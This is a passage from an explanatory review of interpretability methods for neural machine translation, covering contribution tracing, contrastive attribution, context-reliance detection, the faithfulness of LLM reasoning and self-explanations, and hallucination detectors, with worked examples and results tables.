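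In the decoder, cross-attention adds what it reads from the source to a vector that already carries the prefix. If that vector contributes 0.4 to the result, ALTI+ divides the 0.4 among the French words according to their contributions in self-attention. The other 0.6 belongs to the encoder's vectors, which the method traces back further. If the vector at "place" contributes 0.4, and is itself 50% "place" and 30% "taken", this path gives 0.20 to "place" and 0.12 to "taken". Source information can also arrive through the prefix, because lower layers have already written some of it into the vectors there. For layer l, the full calculation is:

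Rˡ = Cˡ(prefix) · Rˡ⁻¹ + Cˡ(encoder) · Cᵉⁿᶜ

R holds the contributions of the source words, and each C is a matrix of contributions from the part named. The first term covers source information already in the prefix vectors, and the second covers what the layer takes from the encoder.

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to a German–English Transformer and to M2M, a model that translates between 100 languages. On average, the word at a given position contributed 41% of the encoder's final vector at that position in the German–English model and 47% in M2M. The word is thus usually well represented, but most of the vector comes from elsewhere in the sentence.

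In almost every layer, the prefix contributed more when attention to the end-of-sentence marker was higher, as expected given the marker's near-zero value vector.

In a Spanish–English example, "for" depended on the earlier "thanks", and "Williams" on "Mr.". M2M drew much less on the source when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. The researchers suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data disrupts the model, much as an artificially altered prefix does, but they say this needs further research. A low source contribution can also help detect hallucinations.

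ALTI+ omits the decoder's feed-forward blocks and stops before the model compares the final vector with the vocabulary. Its scores are therefore the same for every candidate word. It might show that "Vous" contributed to the vector from which the model chose "votre", but not whether "Vous" raised the probability of "votre" relative to "ton".

### Explaining "il" instead of "elle"

Contrastive attribution builds the alternative into the calculation. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, attribute the difference between the scores of the chosen token y and an alternative f, which they call the foil. For gradient times input, the contrastive score of a word with embedding x is:

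S*(x) = ∇ₓ(q(y) − q(f)) · x

Here q is a token's logit. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so S* is the word's ordinary score for y minus its ordinary score for f.

One of their examples is "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", with the French prefix "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et". The next word must be a pronoun for the vase, which is masculine in French, so "il" is right and "elle" is wrong. With invented scores, the calculation could look like this:

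| Word | Score for "il" | Score for "elle" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| it | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| arrived | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| vase (English) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| nouveau | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| vase (French) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Ordinary attribution ranks "it" first because "it" is the main reason the model writes a pronoun at all. But "it" supports "elle" almost as strongly as "il", so it contributes almost nothing to the difference between them. Ranked by that difference, "nouveau", the masculine form of "new", moves from fourth place to first.

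Yin and Neubig saw a similar shift in a real English–French system. Both kinds of explanation showed the English "vase" influencing "il", but the contrastive one also highlighted "nouveau vase". For "votre", ordinary attribution highlighted only English words, while contrastive attribution with "ton" as the foil also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez". These are a few chosen examples, and their systematic tests used the English language models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

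In those tests, the researchers took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and marked the word that makes one of them correct. Contrastive scores generally ranked this word higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the word being explained. But in GPT-2, when the marked word came directly before the explained one, ordinary gradient times input nearly always ranked it first, more often than the contrastive version did. GPT-2's ordinary scores tend to favour the preceding word regardless, so this result may be only weak evidence for the ordinary method. In any case, agreement with a grammatical rule is evidence that an explanation is plausible.

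A second experiment came closer to testing faithfulness by asking ten graduate students to read a text and predict which of two words GPT-2 preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Contrast therefore added only 1.6 percentage points. On the examples GPT-2 got wrong, the contrastive version raised the students' accuracy only from 48.3% to 52.3%.

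Contrastive explanations have since been useful where no word in the source indicates which form to choose. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied systems that translate English speech into three Romance languages. The Italian for "I grew up", for example, uses "cresciuto" or "cresciuta" depending on the speaker's gender. Contrasting the two forms showed that the systems often relied on the sound of "I". They used the voice's formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, more than its pitch. The decoder strongly favoured masculine forms by default, but the audio could override this.

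### Finding the words that depend on earlier sentences

To use contrastive attribution, a researcher has to know which output word to explain and what to contrast it with. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) presents PECoRe, a method that gets both from the model to explain how a translation depends on earlier sentences.

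Suppose a system translates "Are they at the hotel?" after a sentence about a group of women. With that sentence it writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?", and without it "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?". PECoRe proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the translation made with context, "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?", and runs the model over it again without the context. Both runs have the same French prefix at every step.
2. At each token, it measures how much the context changed the model's probabilities.
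3. It marks tokens with unusually large changes, such as "elles", as context-sensitive.
4. For each marked token, it uses gradients to score the words of the earlier sentences and their translations, and keeps the highest-scoring ones as cues.

The best measure for the second step was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens with context (P) and without it (Q):

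D = Σᵥ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

Suppose that after "Sont-", context raises the probability of "elles" from 0.10 to 0.80 and lowers that of "ils" from 0.85 to 0.15, leaving all other words unchanged at a total of 0.05. Then D = 0.80 × ln 8 + 0.15 × ln 0.176, or about 1.40. For "hôtel", which is likely with or without context, D would be close to zero.

The same quantity makes the fourth step contrastive. The gradient of D weights each candidate's gradient by log(P/Q), which is 2.08 for "elles" and −1.73 for "ils". A context word therefore scores highly if it raises the probability of "elles" and lowers that of "ils", and nobody has to name "ils" as the foil. Sarti and colleagues also tried attributing the difference P("elles") − Q("elles"). Subtracting Q("elles") has no effect on the fourth step, because Q doesn't depend on the context and so can't change the gradients of context words.

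Researchers fine-tuned three systems to use earlier sentences, then tested them on 650 English–French examples in which annotators had marked the context-sensitive words and their cues. The larger of the two bilingual systems correctly translated 83% of the ambiguous pronouns in one dataset. It needed the context for only 58% and translated the other 25% correctly without it, often by defaulting to the masculine.

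KL divergence and simpler ratios of the two probabilities agreed well with the annotators when the context had changed the outcome, and less well on the full datasets. A measure based on the context's share of all the gradient scores did poorly. Source and prefix shares call for the same caution, because part of the input can have a large share of the influence even if the word would have been the same without it.

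Gradients were more robust than attention for finding the cues. The best attention head, though chosen using the annotations, lost the most accuracy when PECoRe found the context-sensitive words itself. Results for all methods varied greatly from sentence to sentence.

The annotations understate PECoRe's success because they covered only pronouns and ambiguous words. PECoRe lost points for correctly marking a formal "votre" that matched earlier sentences. The researchers deliberately call this a test of plausibility.

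PECoRe is perhaps most useful when the model makes a mistake. In one unannotated text, a system used the feminine "elles" for a king and a woman travelling together, where French requires "ils". PECoRe traced the pronoun to "foule de femmes du marché" (mob of market women) in the previous sentence. Another system turned the rugby score 26-00 into "26:00", and PECoRe pointed to an earlier "10:00". A third error came from the system's own output, where it had mistranslated "reindeer" as "renards" (foxes). It repeated the mistake in the next sentence, although it correctly wrote "rennes" when it translated that sentence without context.

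Such findings may not extend to other kinds of context. The tested systems had received extra training on pronouns, and Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Train*, found that learning to use context for one purpose hardly helps with another. When they added English–Spanish examples in which gender depended on context to an LLM's training data, the model's accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points on such cases but by only 0.5 on Spanish formality.

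### Swapping "he" and "she"

A researcher can also create the contrast in the source sentence. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) had systems translate pairs of English sentences into Italian, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The librarian should be "la bibliotecaria" in the first translation and "il bibliotecario" in the second. Minimal pair accuracy is the proportion of pairs in which a system gets both right.

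Minimal pair accuracy is stricter than ordinary gender accuracy. A system that ignores the pronoun and always writes the masculine form is right half the time on a balanced test, but its minimal pair accuracy is zero. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, repeated the test with decoder-only models. The last column shows how many of the correct pairs involved stereotypically female jobs.

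| Model | Architecture | Gender accuracy | Minimal pair accuracy | Stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | Encoder-decoder | 42.6% | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| NLLB-200 | Encoder-decoder | 57.0% | 30.2% | 69.1% |
| mBART | Encoder-decoder | 60.9% | 38.5% | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 | Decoder-only | 48.9% | 13.1% | 73.4% |
| TowerBase | Decoder-only | 47.4% | 12.3% | 77.4% |
| TowerInstruct | Decoder-only | 58.6% | 36.7% | 50.4% |

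Most models were better at putting a stereotypically female job into the masculine than a stereotypically male job into the feminine. None of the encoder-decoder systems produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase further trained on translation instructions, was the only model without this imbalance. Its accuracy for women was 52.0%, compared with 23.3% for Llama 2, from which both Tower models derive, but its accuracy for men was lower, at 72.9% compared with 80.8%.

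A translation also counts as wrong if the software can't detect the noun's gender, so the low scores don't all mean that a system ignored the pronoun. To measure the default directly, the 2026 study replaced the pronouns with "they" and recorded which gender each model chose. Instruction tuning made the models more responsive to pronouns and also weakened the masculine default.

The 2025 study also examined attention inside the encoders. "She" comes after "librarian" in the English sentence, so the Italian pronoun can't yet be in the prefix when the decoder writes the noun. Manna and colleagues therefore measured the encoder's attention weight from the job noun to the pronoun. Sentences had about 13 words, so evenly spread attention would give the pronoun about 0.08. One early head in OPUS-MT was well above this level, as were at least two heads in deeper layers of each of the other systems.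 In OPUS-MT and mBART, feminine pronouns received strong attention from a few heads, while masculine pronouns received weaker attention from more heads.

The two English sentences in the behavioural test differ only in the pronoun, so if the job's gender changes correctly, the pronoun caused the change. Both sentences are also ordinary English, which avoids the validity problem of zero vectors. Attention weights can't establish that the pronoun caused the change. A high weight from "librarian" to "she" might have no effect on the Italian, and the decoder could read the gender directly from the vector at "she" without using the vector at "librarian".

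The attention analysis can suggest where to look for the mechanism. When a system translates a female mechanic as "il meccanico", the output doesn't show whether the gender of "she" never reached the vector for "mechanic" or reached it but was overridden by the masculine default. Attention weights could help separate these cases, but Manna and colleagues averaged them only over pairs that the systems had translated correctly. Without the failures for comparison, we can't tell whether the heads they found explain why some translations get the gender right. The comparison between "he" and "she" is also uncertain, because most of the correct pairs involved stereotypically female jobs. Manna and colleagues make no causal claim and recommend activation patching as the next step.

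In a decoder-only model, the vector at "librarian" can't contain information from a pronoun that comes later, so the model would have to get the Italian noun's gender from another location.

### How much depends on the chosen alternative

One objection to contrastive attribution is that the analyst can change the explanation by changing the foil. Yin and Neubig asked why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The important word was "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking". Similarly, if "endroit" is the foil for "lieu", "taken" should matter most, because "place" alone could be translated as either word. If the foil is "raison", which also fits after "Elle a toujours eu", "place" should matter more.

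These explanations are compatible because "dog" explains why the verb suits a dog, while "stop" explains why it describes something unwelcome.

Nor does leaving out the foil avoid the problem. If a researcher applies gradient times input to the log-probability of a token y, the ordinary score is an average of the contrastive scores against every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities:

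S(y) = Σᵥ P(v) S*(y, v)

This follows from differentiating the softmax. Suppose that in the example about the vase, "il" has a probability of 0.55 and "elle" 0.05. "Nouveau" scored 1.1 in the contrast with "elle", so that contrast adds only 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055 to the ordinary score for "nouveau". The ordinary score depends mainly on other likely alternatives, which may have nothing to do with gender.

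The objection is stronger when the analyst can search for a foil that gives the desired answer, or picks one the model was unlikely to write. Reporting the foil's probability would reveal the second problem. Analysts have little freedom when they study gender or formality, because grammar supplies the alternative. They have even less with PECoRe, because the comparison comes from the probabilities the model assigns without context.

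Some evidence also suggests that similar foils give similar explanations. Yin and Neubig took frequent words as targets, contrasted each with 10,000 foils across 500 sentences, and grouped the foils by their explanations. For "he", the foils "she", "her" and "hers" fell into one group. For "black", one group contained mostly other colours and another mostly nationalities and places. Some groups were less tidy, and the result shows that the explanations are consistent without showing that they are faithful. But it makes choosing "her" instead of "she" as the foil less worrying than choosing an unrelated word.

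The researcher also chooses which position in the translation to explain, which can matter as much as the foil. A system that writes "la bibliotecaria" has usually settled the librarian's gender by the time it writes "la". If the researcher contrasts "bibliotecaria" with "bibliotecario", the explanation may just point to "la" in the prefix. To find out whether "she" mattered, the researcher has to contrast "la" with "il", one word earlier.

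## Reasons that the translating model writes itself

An LLM can also write out reasons for a translation. Before translating "It has always taken place.", it might write that "take place" is an idiom and that French uses *avoir lieu*. Researchers call this text reasoning or a chain of thought. The model can also justify a choice afterwards. If a user asks why it wrote "Elle", it might answer that "It" refers to a ceremony in the previous sentence and that *cérémonie* is feminine. Researchers call this answer a self-explanation.

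Reasoning written before a translation and a justification written after it are both behaviour-level explanations, because they give reasons for one output. The model predicts the translation partly from the reasoning, so the reasoning can change the translation. The justification can't have caused the translation, although it may still be accurate.

### Influence, need and description

Readers can easily confuse three claims about the reasons a translating model writes: that they influenced the translation, that the model needed them, and that they describe how the model arrived at the translation. Invented probabilities for "lieu" show how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

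| Text before the translation | Probability of "lieu" |
|---|---|
| The note about the idiom | 0.97 |
| No text | 0.95 |
| A note that "place" means a location | 0.40 |

Replacing the note with a wrong one lowers the probability by 0.57, so the note affects the output, but leaving it out lowers the probability by only 0.02, so the model hardly needs it. Neither result shows that the note describes the model's computation. The model reached "lieu" without the note through a computation it didn't write down, and it may have used the same computation when it did write the note.

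To test a description, a researcher has to change the part of the input that the model gave as its reason. If the model wrote "Elle" because of the ceremony, it should write "Il" when the previous sentence is about a festival, since *festival* is masculine. If it still writes "Elle", the stated reason was wrong. If it switches, the reason was right about what the output depended on, though the model may have used that information in different steps from the ones it described.

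### Did a written analysis change the translation?

Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please Translate Again*, tested a popular way of prompting LLMs to translate as people do. The model first analyses the source, for example by listing idioms it can't translate word for word, then drafts, refines and proofreads a translation. For comparison, the researchers asked the same model for a direct translation and then simply asked it to translate the text again and make it better.

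GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash translated 960 English segments, and 221 documents assembled from them, into eight languages. The table gives average scores on COMET, a neural metric where higher is better.

| Model and input | Direct | Draft after analysis | Refined draft after analysis | Direct, then "translate again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, segments | 83.11 | 83.20 | 83.91 | 84.16 |
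| GPT-4o-mini, documents | 81.67 | 81.86 | 83.33 | 83.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, segments | 84.44 | 84.06 | 84.25 | 84.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, documents | 83.35 | 83.56 | 84.78 | 84.89 |

The analysis by itself made little difference, and it lowered Gemini's score on segments. Most of the improvement came from a second attempt, which worked at least as well without the analysis.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the analysis had influenced GPT-4o-mini's drafts. They gave GPT-4o the source, the analysis, and two translations, one written after the analysis and one written without it. GPT-4o listed the main differences between the translations and decided whether the analysis addressed each one, explicitly or implicitly. It then counted how many of each translation's distinctive choices the analysis reflected. The researchers classed the translation written after the analysis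 as faithful if its count was higher than the other's, neutral if the counts were equal, and unfaithful if its count was lower.

In all eight languages, faithful translations far outnumbered unfaithful ones. But when Wu and colleagues grouped the translations by COMET score, those that had worsened followed the analysis about as often as those that had improved. They suggest that an analysis contains errors as well as useful information, and that the model carries both into the translation.

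This is good evidence that the analysis influences the translation, because the translation written without the analysis shows how many matches would occur anyway. The size of the influence is less certain. GPT-4o could count a difference as "implicitly" addressed, which is a loose standard for a long analysis, and GPT-4o comes from the same family as the model that wrote the translations. "Faithful" here means only that a translation followed its analysis. The experiment didn't test whether the analysis reflects how the model works.

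### Editing the reasoning

A more direct test of influence is to change one step of the reasoning and translate again. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, did this with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. In one example, Qwen3-8B's reasoning rendered the "down" in "a chick's down" in Spanish as "plumilla", a pen nib, instead of "plumón", and the same mistake appeared in the translation.

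The model might have confused the words anyway, so the match doesn't show that the reasoning caused the mistake. To find out whether it did, the researchers had GPT-5.2 look for errors in the reasoning for 100 sentences in each of seven languages. They then edited the reasoning, put it in a new prompt with the source sentence, and had the same model translate with its reasoning mode turned off. The table shows the percentage of errors that each edit resolved in English–Spanish.

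| Edit | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the faulty sentence as uncertain | 0.0% | 54.5% |
| Delete the faulty sentence | 6.1% | 61.4% |
| Keep it and add a note explaining the error | 20.7% | 82.2% |
| Delete it and reason again from that point | 51.2% | 70.3% |
| Replace all the reasoning with text written from the reference translation | 81.7% | 87.1% |

Bao and Carpuat conclude that the reasoning has limited faithfulness. For Qwen3-8B, the results fit a narrower conclusion, that single sentences had little influence but the text as a whole had a lot. Its reasoning averaged 39 sentences, about twice as many as Ministral's, so when the researchers deleted one sentence, a wrong word could easily remain in another. The last edit shows that the model follows the text, but this test is easy because the new reasoning was written to lead to the reference translation.

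Ministral's higher figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how many errors would disappear if the model translated again from unedited reasoning. Some of the flagged errors were not real. Bilingual annotators who checked Qwen3-8B's reasoning confirmed 93% of the flagged errors for Urdu but only 50% for Spanish. The judge had sometimes flagged reasonable choices or applied grammatical rules more strictly than a native speaker would.

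The measure of success may also be unreliable for some languages. In English–Urdu translation, replacing all of Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised its COMET score by about 11 points out of 100, a large improvement, but the researchers counted only one of 399 errors as resolved.

In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with text from another model. DeepSeek-R1 translated better after reading reasoning from the stronger Claude 4 Opus, but Cohere's Command A Reasoning did not. DeepSeek-R1's result shows that reasoning text can influence a translation without describing how the model produced it, since text from a different model could not have been a record of DeepSeek-R1's own process.

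### Does the model need the text?

Turning reasoning off shows whether a model needs it to translate well. Most tests up to early 2026 found that models did not need it. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) compared six Qwen3 models with and without reasoning in ten languages. The difference was usually less than half a point on MetricX, an error score from 0 to 25. Rajaee and colleagues found that four larger models translated slightly worse on average with reasoning. Their xCOMET scores fell by 0.3 points for Claude 4 Opus and up to 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1.

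More reasoning generally did not improve translation. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) made eight models keep reasoning by inserting the word "wait" when the models were about to stop, and 55 of 64 quality scores fell. Without the inserted word, a larger reasoning allowance helped general-purpose models only up to a very small amount of text. Models trained to translate metaphors kept improving up to about 500 tokens on that task, but not consistently on other literary texts.

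Newer results are more favourable to reasoning. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, found that reasoning improved MetricX by 0.1 to 0.4 points in two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4 models, averaged over 54 target languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate English into another language and back, and report that reasoning reliably improved the result. Newer models may reason better about translation, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the Qwen3 models showed no clear benefit in the earlier study. Marmonier and colleagues gave each model the whole document as context, which may have given it more to reason about.

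The need for reasoning also depends on how the model was trained, as Jungo and An (2026), in *The Price of Reasoning*, showed with Swiss legal texts. They trained two Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning, with and without reasoning, and then tested each version both ways. These are the COMET scores:

| Model | Training | Translating without reasoning | Translating with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
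| Qwen3.5 4B | Without reasoning | 79.09 | 81.05 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | With reasoning | 78.61 | 82.05 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Without reasoning | 81.66 | 82.32 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | With reasoning | 80.80 | 82.50 |

The smaller model trained with reasoning scored 3.44 points lower when the reasoning was removed, so its best performance depended on that text. Reasoning was less necessary for the task itself, especially for the larger model, which came within 0.84 points of the best score without reasoning in either training or translation.

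Even when the text a model writes improves its translation, the reasons in that text may not be the cause. Zebaze and colleagues trained a small model to translate English into Xhosa. When they added a larger model's step-by-step explanations to the training examples, the small model scored about 0.5 BLEU lower than when trained on the translations alone. Adding text that contained full or partial attempts at the translation raised BLEU by up to 3.5 points. Using the best of those attempts as the training translations, with no reasoning, worked better still.

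Rajaee and colleagues likewise got better results from reasoning based on drafts. They trained Command A Reasoning on texts that contain a full draft followed by revisions of the difficult sentences. It scored 82.0 on xCOMET, compared with 81.5 after training on the same translations without reasoning. A draft gives the model wording to reuse or improve, so the model can depend on the draft even when it doesn't explain any translation choice.

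All these scores are averages, so they don't show whether the model needed its note about *avoir lieu* to write a particular "lieu". To find out, a researcher would have to remove the note and measure the word's probability again.

### Does the text describe the computation?

Translation research has produced little evidence on this claim. The annotators who checked the Urdu translations judged that 57% of the confirmed reasoning errors did not appear in the output, compared with 16% for Spanish. In those cases, the translation did not follow the stated reasoning. Agreement between the reasoning and the translation is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can copy a decision from its reasoning regardless of what led to that decision.

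Some reasoning is easier to check because its claims are more limited. In *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (2026), a model writes out fragments of example translations before combining them into a new one, so a reader can link parts of the result to particular examples. But the model can ignore the fragments, and sometimes has to, so the paper calls this tracing unreliable in some cases.

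The remaining evidence comes from classification and question answering, not translation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affected a model's answer with those its explanation mentioned, and found that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can change the decision it is meant to explain. This problem is most serious when the request comes before the answer. Asking about a finished translation avoids it, but the model may then invent a reason that fits.

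Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do on similar inputs. Five other LLMs served as observers. If A is the accuracy of their predictions, the normalised gain is:

gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used reasoning instead of explanations.

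Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

In a stricter test, the model must change an input just enough to change its own answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave this task to seven LLMs. When the models predicted whether someone's income exceeded $50,000, 97% of their changes worked, but most were much larger than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% worked.

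The models' general ability made no clear difference in that study. But in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect of size among ten models, including much smaller ones. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When they asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing the text, the explanations became more plausible, as the edits matched human-marked evidence more closely. The explanations did not become more faithful, since the edits changed the models' answers no more reliably than before, and often less reliably.

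The language of an explanation can also affect its faithfulness. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) studied models that explained decisions about texts in languages other than English. Explanations in English often agreed better with human reasons than explanations in the language of the text, but they were frequently less faithful when tested by deleting the words they cited.

A researcher applying the counterfactual test to translation would have to ask about a particular word. Almost any change to an English sentence changes its French translation somewhere, so a model could pass a general version of the test without any information about its own choices. Even "What change would have made you write something other than 'lieu'?" is too easy, because the model could simply suggest replacing "place" with "time". Asking for the smallest change to the previous sentence that would turn "Elle" into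 "Il" is harder, and the researcher can check the answer by having the model translate the edited text in a new conversation.

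## Explaining invented and missing content

Translation systems sometimes invent content that has no basis in the source sentence, or omit content from it. These errors are a practical test of explanations because annotators can find them by comparing the source and the translation, without knowing anything about the model. An explanation that reflects how the model works should help distinguish translations with these errors from correct ones.

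Researchers call the inventions hallucinations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, distinguish three types, with these examples from a German–English system:

| Type | Meaning of the German source | System's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply, marvel at the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
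| Strongly detached | Bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm…" |
| Oscillatory (repetitive) | When the rules make a compromise impossible, the term is "aporia" | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |

Under-translation is the omission of source content, and even one missing syllable can be serious. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which a Chinese sentence begins with "bu xing", literally "not fortunate". The system left out "bu" and wrote "fortunately, Murillo knew that".

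Guerreiro and colleagues treat under-translation as a separate error, but one translation can both invent and omit content. For example, the sentence about friendly staff also omits the rooms, the windows and the view.

### Does a hallucinating model ignore the source?

An obvious explanation for a hallucination is that the model has stopped using the source and is just continuing its own text. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) described the problem and a way to trigger it. According to *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), the 2018 study inserted random tokens into source sentences and examined the attention of recurrent models. When a model hallucinated, its attention kept returning to the same few source tokens. Later researchers treated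 heavy attention to the end-of-sentence marker as a particular warning sign.

Guerreiro and colleagues tested such signs on hallucinations that arose from unaltered inputs. They trained a Transformer on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. Professional translators then annotated 3,415 outputs that various detectors had flagged as suspicious. Even in this selection, 60% of the translations were correct and only 294 were hallucinations.

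Almost all the translations flagged for high attention to the end marker were correct. This fits the earlier evidence that models attend to the marker when predicting the next word requires little information from the source. Another attention measure, the proportion of source words that receive very little total attention, worked much better. But nearly all the hallucinations it found also had a low average log-probability per token (a high perplexity). This average was the best detector that didn't need a reference translation, and it requires almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. It is a poor explanation, though, because a model can assign low probabilities either when it ignores the source or when it encounters a rare word.

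### The source's share of a translation

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested the explanation more directly on the same data. They used ALTI+, which tracks contributions through the layers, to estimate how much of each output token came from the source. They then averaged these estimates over the translation, which should give a low value if the translation is detached from the source.

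They compared this with external measures, which check the translation against the source using models other than the one that produced it. LaBSE turns sentences in different languages into vectors whose cosine measures how similar the sentences are in meaning. A model trained on the inference dataset XNLI estimates whether the source implies the translation and whether the translation implies the source. COMET-QE estimates translation quality without a reference translation.

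In the table, AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination, so guessing would score 50%. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector's threshold is set to find 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
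|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability (internal) | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| ALTI+ (internal) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE (external) | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| XNLI (external) | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |
| COMET-QE (external) | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ was twice as precise as log-probability and almost as precise as LaBSE. Across all types of hallucination, LaBSE and XNLI were clearly better than ALTI+ and log-probability. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging hurts ALTI+ when only part of a translation is invented. The ALTI+ scores of strongly detached hallucinations formed two clusters, one resembling full hallucinations and the other ordinary errors. A low source share therefore seems to describe only some hallucinations well.

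These precisions would be lower in ordinary use, where hallucinations are much rarer. Suppose a detector finds 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of other translations. About 90% of its warnings are correct when 9% of translations are hallucinations, but only about 15% are correct when 0.2% of translations are.

### Contributions that stay in one place

Xu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the source's share. They altered English sentences by misspelling or capitalising words or inserting a token, and collected 2,200 cases in which this turned a reasonable Chinese translation into an apparently unrelated one. Relevance propagation gave the source a slightly larger share in the hallucinations than in the original translations, by about 0.1. The end marker's contribution also hardly differed, at 10.8% in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the originals.

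During hallucinations, the source contributions changed unusually little from one output token to the next. Normally they shift between source words as the decoder translates different parts of the sentence. Xu and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the source contributions at successive steps, also averaging over short windows of tokens. If two source words contribute 0.5 and 0.1 to one token, then 0.1 and 0.5 to the next, the cosine similarity is 0.38. If the contributions stay at 0.5 and 0.1, it is 1.

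Attention weights also stayed in place when the output was repetitive, but moved more than usual in other hallucinations. Someone looking only at attention would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the two groups.

The researchers trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on the artificial cases, using the stability of the contributions and the amounts from the first and last source words. They tested it on 831 translations of unaltered sentences, 300 of which annotators had marked as hallucinations. The German–English texts were EU legislation and the English–Chinese ones were TED talks. These are the AUC scores:

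| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using relevance propagation | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| Same classifier using attention | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER sentence similarity | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on artificial errors | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Translation model's probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

The stability measures mattered most to the relevance-based classifier. Its scores fell to 76.6 and 80.0 without them, compared with 92.7 and 96.1 without the contributions of individual words. In a small trial on 10,000 news sentences, nine of the 20 translations it rated most suspicious were hallucinations.

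The internal signal did best in this comparison, which didn't include LaBSE. LASER, the sentence-similarity model that Xu and colleagues used, had also done badly in the comparison by Dale and colleagues. The translation model's probability for its own output, the best simple signal for Guerreiro and colleagues, was no better than guessing here. Xu and colleagues found that it could be low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common words.

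The disagreement about the source's share is harder to resolve because the two studies used different attribution methods, languages and ways of obtaining hallucinations, and neither applied both methods to the same translations.

A third study, *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022), applied integrated gradients to a Romanian–English Transformer trained on noisy data. Attributions were spread over more source words in hallucinations than in good translations, with an average entropy of 3.91 compared with 3.51, whereas Xu and colleagues had found contributions concentrated on fewer words. Tang and colleagues used rougher labels, counting every translation rated below 25 out of 100 as a hallucination.

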